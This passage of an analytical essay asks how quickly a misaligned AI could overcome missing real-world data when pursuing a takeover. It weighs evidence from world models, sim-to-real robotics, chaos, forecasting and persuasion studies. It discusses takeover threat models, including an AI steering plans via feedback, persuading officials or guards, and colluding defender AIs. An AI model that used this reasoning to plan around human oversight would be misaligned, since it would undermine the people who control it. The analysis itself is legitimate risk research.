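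Safety margins only work when the designer knows roughly how wrong the estimate could be, which usually takes tests to learn. A bridge builder can rely on doubling a beam's thickness because earlier builders learned how beams behave under load. Small chances of failure also add up across new parts, as they do across the steps of a long plan. If 50 independent parts each have a 95% chance of working, all of them will work only about 8% of the time. Spare parts and backup plans would improve those odds, but a designer who doesn't know why a part fails may add a backup that fails for the same reason.

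The critics have the stronger argument on whether an AI could get an entirely new technology right without a prototype, but their claim is limited. The post's author thinks people could delay the technology "by years" if the AI's operators wanted to and had some cooperation from the rest of the world. The author also expects the obstacle to shrink over the coming decades as factories and robots improve, and says an AI wouldn't need nanotechnology to do great harm or gain control of human institutions.

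Nobody has worked out how long the delay would be. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It quotes Cotra's view that a large population of superhuman AIs might produce molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Sokolsky's estimate is at least 15 times longer, and neither figure is based on a list of the experiments the work would require. Epoch AI proposes that researchers specify a technology and an AI workforce, then estimate the time and resources needed. It could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's study of solar power built by robots.

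Epoch AI's historical examples show how far theory can get ahead of practice. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, but that gunpowder rockets could not. He was right, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful predictions. Even so, Tsiolkovsky's case suggests that an AI might identify a workable design principle very early and still have most of the engineering ahead of it.

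### Can a system trained on the past produce a new theory?

All of this assumes that an AI can come up with good hypotheses. In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) deny that AI can do this as humans do. They argue that AI predicts from existing data, which makes it "largely backward-looking and imitative", whereas people form theories about causes and then run experiments to produce new data.

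Felin and Holweg's main example is flight. Before the Wright brothers succeeded, a system that extrapolated from the record of failed machines would have predicted another failure. An inventor has to believe in something the data don't yet support, at least long enough to test it. They call this mismatch a data-belief asymmetry and see it as the source of new knowledge.

They support the contrast with figures on language learning. They estimate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, while the leading models of early 2024 trained on about 13 trillion tokens, roughly 350,000 times as many. The comparison is good evidence that children and models learn differently and that models need far more text, but it doesn't show that a trained model can't form a theory.

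An AI also doesn't have to believe an unlikely theory to test it. If it gives a design a 2% chance of working, and success would be worth a hundred times the cost of the test, the test is worth running. A system that predicts accurately and weighs costs against expected benefits could therefore choose to do what the Wrights did without sharing their optimism.

The paper's description fits newer systems badly. Felin and Holweg describe models that learn to predict the next word, but GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games and used them to plan. Their argument still holds in one respect, because new knowledge about the world often requires someone to intervene in it, and Astra also had to act in the games to learn their rules. This supports the claim that an AI would need experiments, but gives no reason to think it would be bad at designing them.

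### Mathematics and the laboratory

Reasoning is most likely to replace experiment in mathematics, where a proof needs no outside data. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI whose answers a computer can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that in September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved. The corrections make the two scores hard to compare exactly, but they can't explain most of the rise.

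This result is strong evidence that AI can do more than repeat what is in its training data. It is less informative about delay, because mathematics doesn't require waiting for a cell to grow or a factory to retool. Astra was also given problems with definite answers, so it didn't have to decide which questions were worth asking.

On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first discovery from the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. They first noticed it as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to search a large database of DNA sequences for interesting new examples of one family of enzymes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that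 about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of short repeats beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria.

According to Anthropic, the search would have taken an experienced scientist weeks or months. If all the agents ran throughout, they spent almost 20,000 hours on it in total, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. So the time saved came from running many copies at once, and it isn't evidence that Claude searched more efficiently than a biologist would have. Efficiency would hardly matter, though, to an AI that needed results quickly and had enough computers.

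The search needed no new experiment because other scientists had already sequenced the DNA, but finding out what the enzyme system does requires experiments. Anthropic says that its function is still unknown, although early experiments suggest that it might be programmable, as CRISPR is. Human scientists carried out all the experiments. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results were interesting but didn't demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises a widely shared post in which another biologist called finding a strange cluster of genes the easy part.

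It's also uncertain whether Claude found the pattern first, or even independently. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his team had already found it in research it hadn't yet published. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. The company denies this, and outsiders can't yet tell. If the finding did come from the conversations, then people supplied the data, and the finding would show little about what an AI can discover. Scripps News notes that mathematicians made similar complaints after OpenAI announced that it had solved a famous problem.

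A less disputed test shows how better reasoning can reduce laboratory work. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do, and two outside companies made and tested them. *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, from pharmaphorum, reports success rates of 22.6% and 26.7% for two models that worked on all 15 targets in one session, and 35.1% when Claude worked on each target separately. Anthropic considers 10–15% typical for the field.

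Suppose a laboratory wants a 95% chance of at least one working design, and each design succeeds or fails independently. It must test 23 designs if the success rate is 12.5%, but only seven if the rate is 35.1%. The higher rate saves a lot of material but may not shorten testing, because a laboratory can test 23 designs in the same batch as seven. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that designing a binder has historically taken months per target, while physical testing still takes weeks regardless of the software. Faster design can therefore remove most of the wait before the first batch, but not the weeks needed to test it.

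Success rates for individual targets varied widely around these averages, from 90% down to zero, and Claude found no working binder for one of the 15. When every design for a target fails, the laboratory has to make and test another batch, and the AI has to wait a few more weeks for the results.

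## Practising in simulated environments

An AI that has to wait weeks for a laboratory result could spend the time practising in a world model, a program that predicts the effects of actions. Failed attempts there use only computing time, and nobody outside sees them. If simulated attempts could replace most real ones, premise 3 would fail, and *n* would shrink to the few real attempts needed to check that the practice had worked.

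### The loop

Systems that learn in simulation generally repeat four steps:

1. Build a world model, either by writing down the rules or by training a network on recordings.
2. Practise in the model until a policy does well there.
3. Use the policy in the real world and record what happens.
4. Correct the model wherever its predictions were wrong, and go back to step 2.

Only the third step uses up real attempts, so the delay depends on how many times the AI has to go round.

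One round is often too few, because practice changes what the AI does. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a study of robot learning, points out that an improved policy makes different mistakes from those in the model's training data, so it reaches situations the model predicts badly. Training the model on recordings of the policy's own attempts can fix this. In *VLAW* (2026), those recordings, including failures, were crucial to an accurate model. A model trained only on expert demonstrations predicted much worse.

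The loop may save fewer real attempts than people expect. *WorldSample* (2026) added a learned world model to a robot's real-world training, which raised average success on five tasks from 56% to 82%. On two of the tasks, the robot needed 50% and 33% fewer real steps, which is a worthwhile saving but still leaves at least half of the real practice.

### Written rules and learned models

Programmers write the rules of some simulators by hand, as with AlphaZero's Go board or the physics software engineers use. These simulators are only as good as the programmers' knowledge, but an AI that can read the code may need little practice. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra the source code of 16 simulated tasks and had it write programs to perform them. In a task where it had to find a key and unlock a door, the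 agent reached the target success rate after 1,789 trial steps, while DreamerV3, which learns its own world model as it plays, needed 400,000.

The agent's advantage was much smaller when the task required fine physical control. It needed about 530,000 steps to make a two-legged figure walk, compared with 633,000 for a standard reinforcement-learning method. Its programs scored half as well as simple imitation on a set of simulated-hand tasks where it could use only existing recordings. Knowing the equations of motion evidently doesn't make it easy to write a program for balancing or gripping.

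Other simulators learn the rules from recordings. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* describes one that learned from 44,000 hours of first-person video of people, with no hand-written physics. The simulator infers what action took place between one moment and the next, and further training fits it to a particular robot. This approach works even when nobody knows the rules, if someone has filmed enough examples.

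### How small errors grow

A result called the simulation lemma limits how wrong a world model can be about a policy. The limit applies to the gap between the total reward the policy would earn in the model and the total it would earn in the world. In the form given by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, with slightly simpler notation, it is:

gap ≤ γ × *p* × *R* × *H*² + *e* × *H*

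Here *p* is the largest chance that the model gets the next state wrong, *R* is the most reward available in one step, and *e* is the largest error in a predicted reward. The discount factor γ, just below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and *H* = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that still matter.

The square appears here, as in the bound on copying an expert, because a longer horizon leaves room for more mistakes and each mistake can spoil more steps. If *p* is 0.001, *R* is 1 and the model predicts rewards perfectly, the gap over a horizon of 100 steps is at most 9.9 out of a possible 100. Over 1,000 steps, the limit rises to 999 out of a possible 1,000, which guarantees almost nothing.

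*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the usual formula is too pessimistic about long horizons. If the calculation counts only the first mistake in each run, the limit of 999 falls to about 500. The gap also grows more slowly, in proportion to *H*, for a plan that simply succeeds or fails, because its total reward can't exceed 1 however long it takes. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this rate as the best anyone can hope for in general. These are worst cases. In *Embodied Graph* (2026), a world model's error stayed nearly constant over as many as 500 imagined steps.

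Planning makes the problem worse because a planner searches for the plans the model rates most highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. Suppose one plan in 1,000 would work, and the model correctly predicts whether a plan will work 99% of the time. If a planner checks all 1,000, the model will predict success for about 11, and about ten of those (91%) will fail.

A second version of the lemma covers part of this problem. It measures the model's error only in the situations its training data covered, then adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. That term also grows with the square of the horizon. According to Luo and colleagues, this is why some researchers run a policy for fewer than ten steps at a time inside a learned model. Novel plans depart from the recorded behaviour by definition, so the model's predictions of success are least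 reliable for them.

### Diamonds from recordings

The best-known test of learning from recordings alone is finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which requires a player to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 learned to do it without human examples, but took up to 100 million steps of live play, or nearly 1,400 hours.

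In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a system, Dreamer 4, without live play. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, including every key press and mouse movement. It first learned to predict the next frames of video. It then learned to copy the players and to recognise when they had completed a task, and finally practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions. The training penalised it for straying far from the copied behaviour, which helped to keep it in situations it could predict.

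In 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. It found diamonds in about seven games (0.7%). Practising in the model worked better than only copying the recordings, especially for the later, harder items. This is good evidence that an AI can get better at a long task without acting in the real environment, but weak evidence about novel tasks, because the recordings showed people doing what Dreamer 4 had to do.

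Practice in a learned model isn't always faster than real time. Dreamer 4's model runs at about the speed of the game on a single processor, so any time saved comes from running many copies at once.

Another experiment in the same paper is more relevant to missing data. Minecraft has two regions, the Nether and the End, that look nothing like its main world. A model trained only on the main world predicted the Nether poorly. Hafner and colleagues then added video from both regions but left out the key presses. The model gained 76% or 80% of the benefit that the key presses would have given, depending on the measure. It had learned what the keys do in the main world and what the other regions look like, and could mostly combine the two. So an AI may not need to practise somewhere itself, but it does need footage of others acting there.

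By 2026 the record without live play had risen to 5.5% of games (again seven successes, this time in 128 games). Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) set it in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, using one model that generates video of how a skilled player would continue and a second that works out which keys would produce that video. When the second model had to learn from scratch, through 140 hours of live play, the system made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of games but never found a diamond. Ryu and colleagues attribute this partly to the system's mistakes, which led to situations that human players rarely get into and the video model couldn't handle.

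These results understate what AI can do in Minecraft. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes language-model agents that beat the whole game by writing programs to play it. The agents probably benefited from the enormous amount that people have written about Minecraft.

### From a simulator to a real robot

Minecraft recordings come from the same game the AI will play, but a robot that practises in a simulator must then act in the real world, which differs from the simulator. The resulting loss of performance is called the simulation-to-reality gap.

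*RESET* (2026) shows that a robot can need very little real data. From one demonstration on one robot, the system wrote control programs and improved them in simulation, using between 100 and 320 simulated episodes per task and robot. The researchers then ran the programs on four real robots without changing them, and 223 of 280 trials succeeded. One pair of robot arms succeeded 95% of the time without any demonstration of its own. A humanoid robot succeeded only 33% of the time in reality, compared with 84% in simulation.

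Other projects from 2026 used no real demonstrations. *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* covers a medical scanning robot, and *SimRetract* covers a robot that takes over an instrument from a surgeon. *Zero-HLM* covers a humanoid that walks and handles objects. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* and *AffordSim* cover robot arms that handle everyday objects.

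| Task | Source | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning an ultrasound probe | *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity* | 97.5% of 400 episodes |
| Grasping a surgical retractor | *SimRetract* | 90% of 50 trials |
| Walking to objects and handling them | *Zero-HLM* | 66.7% on average |
| Handling objects with an arm | *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer* | 35% on average |
| Placing, pouring and hanging objects | *AffordSim* | 25% on average, for the best of five methods |

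The tasks and tests differ too much for a ranking, but they show that simulated practice is sometimes almost as good as real practice and sometimes nearly useless. Results in simulation don't always reveal which. In *SimRetract*, removing a step that marks the instrument in the robot's camera image lowered the success rate by six percentage points in simulation but by 68 points on the real robot, from 90% to 22%. An AI that had tested both versions only in simulation would have concluded that the step hardly mattered.

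However, a simulator can be a reliable guide once someone has checked it against real trials. *RESET* recreated the exact layout of each real trial in simulation and ran the same program. For two of the robots, the simulated and real outcomes matched in 95% and 90% of cases.

Simulated practice can even work better than real practice, because it is easy to vary the conditions in a simulator. In *Zero-HLM*, 100 simulated demonstrations per task worked about as well as 100 real ones, with success rates of 43.3% and 46.7%. With 800 simulated demonstrations, the success rate rose to 66.7%. When the researchers moved the robot's starting point, the table or the objects, the robot with more simulated practice succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the one trained on real demonstrations.

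Practice inside learned models also helps real robots. It raised average success from 43.4% to 75.1% in *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), and from 59.1% to 70.8% in *Physical Canvas* (2026). A weaker policy in *Physical Canvas* stayed at 0% success on two of its four tasks, probably because it succeeded too rarely for training to reinforce anything.

Some of the skill carries over to new tasks. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) tested a model on long tasks it hadn't practised, and its success rate rose from 0.4% before training to 39.0% after. In another simulator, with tasks and scenes new to it, the trained model succeeded 37.3% of the time, compared with 5.4% for the untrained version. So far, though, the skill has transferred only from one set of robot tasks to another.

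### The cost of accurate physics

People already know the rules behind some of the facts about nature that a plan might need. Quantum mechanics governs molecules, so in principle an AI could calculate how a new material would behave instead of making it. In practice, the calculation soon requires too much computing power. The amount of computation in one standard high-accuracy method rises with the seventh power of the size of the system. Doubling the number of electrons multiplies the computation by 128, and a computer a million times as powerful could handle a system only about seven times as large.

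Simulating long enough periods is a separate problem. Simulations that track atoms' movements have to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating a protein that takes a thousandth of a second to fold would therefore require about a trillion steps.

The first reply is that an AI could use approximations. The computing time for a common one rises with the cube of the system's size, so doubling the size takes only eight times as long. But its simpler versions model weak attractions between molecules poorly, and those attractions can determine whether a tiny machine works or sticks to itself. If the design allows it, an engineer could make the parts big and stiff enough that such details don't matter.

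An AI can often predict the result of a process without simulating each step. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without running the trillion steps of a folding simulation. It succeeded with most natural proteins even though computer scientists had proved that simplified versions of protein folding are extremely hard in the worst case. So even if a general method scales badly, an AI may still be able to solve the particular cases it needs to solve.

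AlphaFold's shortcut depended on laboratory measurements, but an AI can also train a fast predictor on the results of slow calculations for small systems. It would then have to assume that the calculations were accurate and that the pattern held for larger systems. For a kind of material nobody has made, it couldn't check either assumption without an experiment. The computational limit is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an AI could design something wholly new by calculation alone, but a weak reason to doubt that it could improve on things chemists have already measured.

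### Twelve bounces

More computing power doesn't help with some predictions. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict, because small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Weather simulations, for example, become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days.

Heninger's main example, on a page for the research group AI Impacts, is a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces between three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the disks are at least *L* = 5 cm apart. Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart:

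1. They hit the curved disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*.
2. A bounce doubles that difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other.
3. By the time they have travelled the distance *L*, they are at least 2*L*/*R* × *d* apart, which is 5*d*.

The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown about 244 million times, so an initial uncertainty the width of an atom has become 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk. Nobody can then predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. Better measurement helps very little. A player who knew the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimetre could predict about six bounces, and one who knew it 10,000 times as precisely could predict about 12.

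The simulation lemma has the same limit. A version in *On Training in Imagination* (2026) applies only when the discount factor, γ, times the growth in small differences per step is less than 1. With fivefold growth, γ would have to be below 0.2, and the horizon would be barely more than one step.

One objection to the argument that chaos prevents an AI from planning is that it would also rule out human planning. Cortés and the Wright brothers carried out long projects in a world that was just as chaotic, so chaos alone can't stop an AI from doing the same. The argument would need to show that humans have already found nearly everything that can be predicted, and nobody has shown that.

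Heninger accepts part of this. He notes that professional pinball players do well by avoiding the chaotic parts of the board. They catch the ball with a flipper, then aim for a ramp that brings it back. A system's averages are often predictable even when its exact course isn't, and an AI could plan around those averages. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) also questions Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. It argues that intelligence still gives some advantage in a chaotic world, and that humans are bad at many things that aren't chaotic.

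Feedback is an even better answer. If a player could measure the ball after every bounce and nudge it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path, the error would never grow beyond about half a millimetre before the next correction, so the player wouldn't need to predict the twelfth bounce. People steer ships and run companies in much the same way.

Chaos rules out the most extreme stories, in which an AI says one carefully chosen sentence and a long chain of consequences leads to its victory, but not a plan that the AI keeps adjusting. Each adjustment requires the AI to observe the situation and act again in time, and people may notice those actions. An AI that had to keep adjusting its plan would therefore have less opportunity to finish all its planning in private.

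### Which gaps simulation can close

Simulation supplies practised skill better than it supplies the other two kinds of missing data. It works when somebody knows the rules or has recorded enough examples, as with robot arms and Minecraft. Software is the easiest case, because an AI can often install a copy of a program and practise on it, with no gap between simulation and reality. Fine physical control is harder, as the humanoid in *RESET* showed, and may take several rounds of real trials.

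An AI can use simulation to work out what known laws and measurements imply about nature. For new materials and machines, the calculation is often too inaccurate or needs too much computing power, so the AI would still have to wait for laboratory tests, though with fewer candidates to test.

Simulation helps least with current facts about particular people and systems, because the simulator must be given those facts first. If a model of a ministry has the wrong person making the decisions, it will give wrong answers however long the AI practises in it. Even with the right person, the AI would need a good model of how that person reacts. *Physical AI* notes that testing what an AI has learned in a model also takes real interaction or recordings kept back from training. No such recordings would exist for an unprecedented plan as a whole, so its first complete test would be the real attempt.

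## Predicting people, rivals and institutions

Nearly every takeover plan depends on how people respond, such as whether a customer pays, a regulator objects or an engineer switches off a server. People are harder to model than a robot arm, and they may change their behaviour once they realise what somebody is trying to do to them. An AI that can't foresee their reactions has to discover them by acting.

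### Long plans and diminishing returns

Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence would help little here. They classify goals by how soon people can judge the result. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal because engineers can test the design before construction, while a ten-year company strategy is a long-term goal because nobody can assess it confidently until the company has carried it out. Their Claim 1 is that information-processing skill has diminishing returns as the time horizon lengthens.

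Barak and Edelman use weather forecasting as their model case. Technology has made forecasts much more accurate, but accuracy still drops sharply as forecasts extend further ahead, and complex models gradually lose their advantage over simple ones. They expect the same in economics and politics, where large numbers of people react to one another.

They then compare two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. Both benefit fully from AI in engineering, so they differ only in who sets the strategy, where AI would have a small advantage under Claim 1. A misaligned AI with long-term goals would be in the second firm's position, facing people who had powerful short-term AI of their own.

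Unlike a weather forecaster, a strategist also changes the situation. In a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay, AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that chaos erases information only in systems that settle into a stable long-run pattern. Wealth and technology have kept growing instead, so an early gain can last. Barak replied that a simple rule can usually capture the lasting part of such a system, and that the rest is noise.

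His reply is reasonable for forecasting but doesn't account for accumulation. If two firms start out equal and one grows 1% faster every month, it will be 3.3 times the size of the other after ten years, even if its managers never look more than a month ahead. Short-term advantages can therefore add up to a long-term one, unless the rival matches them.

Barak and Edelman think the rival would have it, because people would use AI too. That depends on whether keeping a human in charge puts the rival at a disadvantage. They mention in a footnote that teams of humans and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would add nothing. Humans may always have something to add to company strategy, but that isn't guaranteed.

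People competing with a misaligned AI also need AI tools they can trust. One commenter pointed out that if misalignment is widespread, the systems defending people might help that AI instead. Barak and Edelman's comparison is most reassuring if only the AI with long-term goals is misaligned.

### What Swedish conscripts became

Barak and Edelman also draw on intelligence tests that the Swedish army gave to young men. They reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. In the figures they cite, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged only about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and members of parliament about 0.7. Doctors averaged 1.2, though the chief executives earned three times as much.

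Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied similar records for 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 ran companies. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. A psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence and emotional stability predicted who would become a chief executive better than the intelligence score did. These two measures and height together still left most of the outcome unexplained. For every large-company chief executive, there were more than 100 managers who had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive but didn't get such a job during the seven years studied.

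These results support Barak and Edelman's view that leadership takes more than fast thinking. But Adams and colleagues also found that pay and company size rose almost in a straight line with the traits. The relationship was weak, though it showed little sign of the levelling-off one might expect from Claim 1. The test has only nine grades, and everyone in roughly the top 4% gets the highest, so it can't show whether exceptional ability brings further gains.

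Several readers noted that employers who want many qualities will rarely find someone exceptional at any one of them. Suppose a job depends equally on twelve unrelated traits, and a candidate is three standard deviations above average on the twelve combined. They will typically be only 3/√12, or 0.87, standard deviations above average on each trait. Swedish chief executives score almost exactly this far above average on intelligence, so their scores are compatible with intelligence mattering as much as any other trait in the job.

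On the same assumptions, an AI that was ten standard deviations above average on one trait and average on the other eleven would do about as well as that candidate (10/√12 is 2.9). Nobody knows whether returns stay linear that far out, and the Swedish data can't show whether they do, because no conscript scored anywhere near that level. One of the essay's two authors, apparently Edelman, agreed in a reply that the point about chief executives "might be the weakest in the article".

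### Decisions that happen only once

A strategist may also have too little data to learn from. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay apply this argument to war. In their account, AI makes predictions easy to produce, but the predictions are useful only when the data is good and someone has judged what matters. Military logistics often meets both conditions, but strategy usually meets neither because wars are rare and differ from one another, enemies deliberately corrupt the data, and leaders disagree about their goals.

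Business strategy has a similar problem, because a model trained on executives' careers would have few examples, and their labels would be unreliable. Barak and Edelman mention that Steve Jobs did far better at Apple than at NeXT, the computer company he founded between his two periods at Apple, and that it isn't always clear, even in hindsight, whether an executive succeeded.

However, human strategists face the same shortage. A general in an unprecedented war must also reason from loosely similar cases, as Pizarro did from Cortés's conquest of Mexico. Missing data makes everyone's strategy worse, and it gives humans an advantage over an AI only if they reason better without it. They might, since generals and executives have spent their lives among the sort of people they are trying to outwit.

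Goldfarb and Lindsay's point about judgement also applies less to a misaligned AI than to an army. They expect people to stay important partly because someone has to decide which outcomes are worth having. A misaligned AI would already have goals of its own, so it wouldn't need a cabinet to agree on its aims, as an army does. It would still have to weigh one risk against another.

### Crowds and individuals

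Language models predict groups much better than they predict individuals. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments that measured how a message or piece of information changed the answers of representative samples of Americans. They asked GPT-4 to answer as various kinds of American would, with and without the message. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real ones. The correlation was just as high for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 couldn't have memorised, but the model tended to exaggerate the size of the effects.

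This result is evidence against premise 3, that an AI can fill its data gap only through real attempts. An AI choosing between two messages for the public might get most of the benefit of a trial without running one. But the experiments measured what people said in a survey a few minutes later, and most used the kinds of messages that social scientists have tested for decades.

A digital twin is a simulation of one person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, built twins by giving a language model each person's answers to about 500 questions. They then put the people and their twins through 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also differed less from one another than the people's did.

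If the answers follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.2 lets a predictor correctly guess whether someone will be above or below average 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A correlation of 0.85 would raise that to 82%.

Richer data can improve predictions about people. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) used two-hour interviews to simulate individuals. The simulations matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. That survey asks mostly about settled attitudes and circumstances, which an interview is likely to reveal. An official's reaction to an unfamiliar crisis is harder to predict, and even the official may not know it in advance.

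There may also be a physical limit to how well an AI can predict people. AI Impacts notes that some brain activity is chaotic, with small differences growing in less than a second, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original in those respects. It infers that an AI couldn't find the ideal words to say to someone by trying thousands of sentences on a simulated copy. That may be true, but much of what people do doesn't depend on single neurons, and colleagues can often predict who will object at a meeting.

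### Forecasting the news

Forecasting tournaments test predictions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have read the answers. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, and the best language model scored 0.101.

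AI systems have since caught up with many human forecasters. On Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs a cup each season, the best AI entrant came eighth in summer 2025. In 2026 an AI won a cup for the first time.

Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. That prediction looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2025. One cup doesn't refute it, though, because the cup's questions cover more than geopolitics and most of its human entrants compete alone.

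Another limitation of tournaments is that they test forecasts of what will happen, while a planner has to know what will happen if it takes a particular action. An AI could be excellent at predicting elections and still not know how a government would respond to a threat that nobody has made before. The survey experiments are closer to what a planner needs because they measure the effect of doing something, but the people in them weren't trying to defeat anyone.

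### Winning arguments at machine speed

Persuasion can reduce the need for prediction, because an AI that can change people's minds doesn't have to guess what they would have done otherwise. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with persuasion, comparing it to trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. A reader replied that people are clearly better than other dogs at getting a bone from a dog, because they can distract it or offer something it likes more.

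*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence than dogs do. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

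| Persuader | Preparation | Shift beyond the control group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using a tool based on the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
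| AI (several leading models) | A prompt telling it to provide information | About 12.9 |

No individual human persuader in the first two experiments reliably did better than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

The AI seems to have won by writing more and faster, rather than by understanding each person better. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When held to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. These limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups the number of claims closely tracked how far opinions moved. Accuracy mattered less, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was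 making things up.

So Barak and Edelman may have been partly right about the limits of cleverness, since the AI was no more persuasive than an expert when it wrote at the same pace. But they were wrong if they took this to mean that AI would have little advantage, because a misaligned AI would have no reason to write that slowly.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

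Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction was that AI would do no better than trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The donations cost people money, so they are some evidence against this prediction. But many people are glad to give a few pence to a respected charity, and the experiment doesn't show that an AI could talk a guard into opening a gate. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested strangers who had chosen to take part in paid online studies, whereas an official who knew that an AI might be trying to manipulate her could stop replying.

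Most of the effect also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. They detected no effect on a new decision about donating. An AI whose plan relied on changing people's minds would have to act quickly or keep the conversations going.

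### Opponents who adapt

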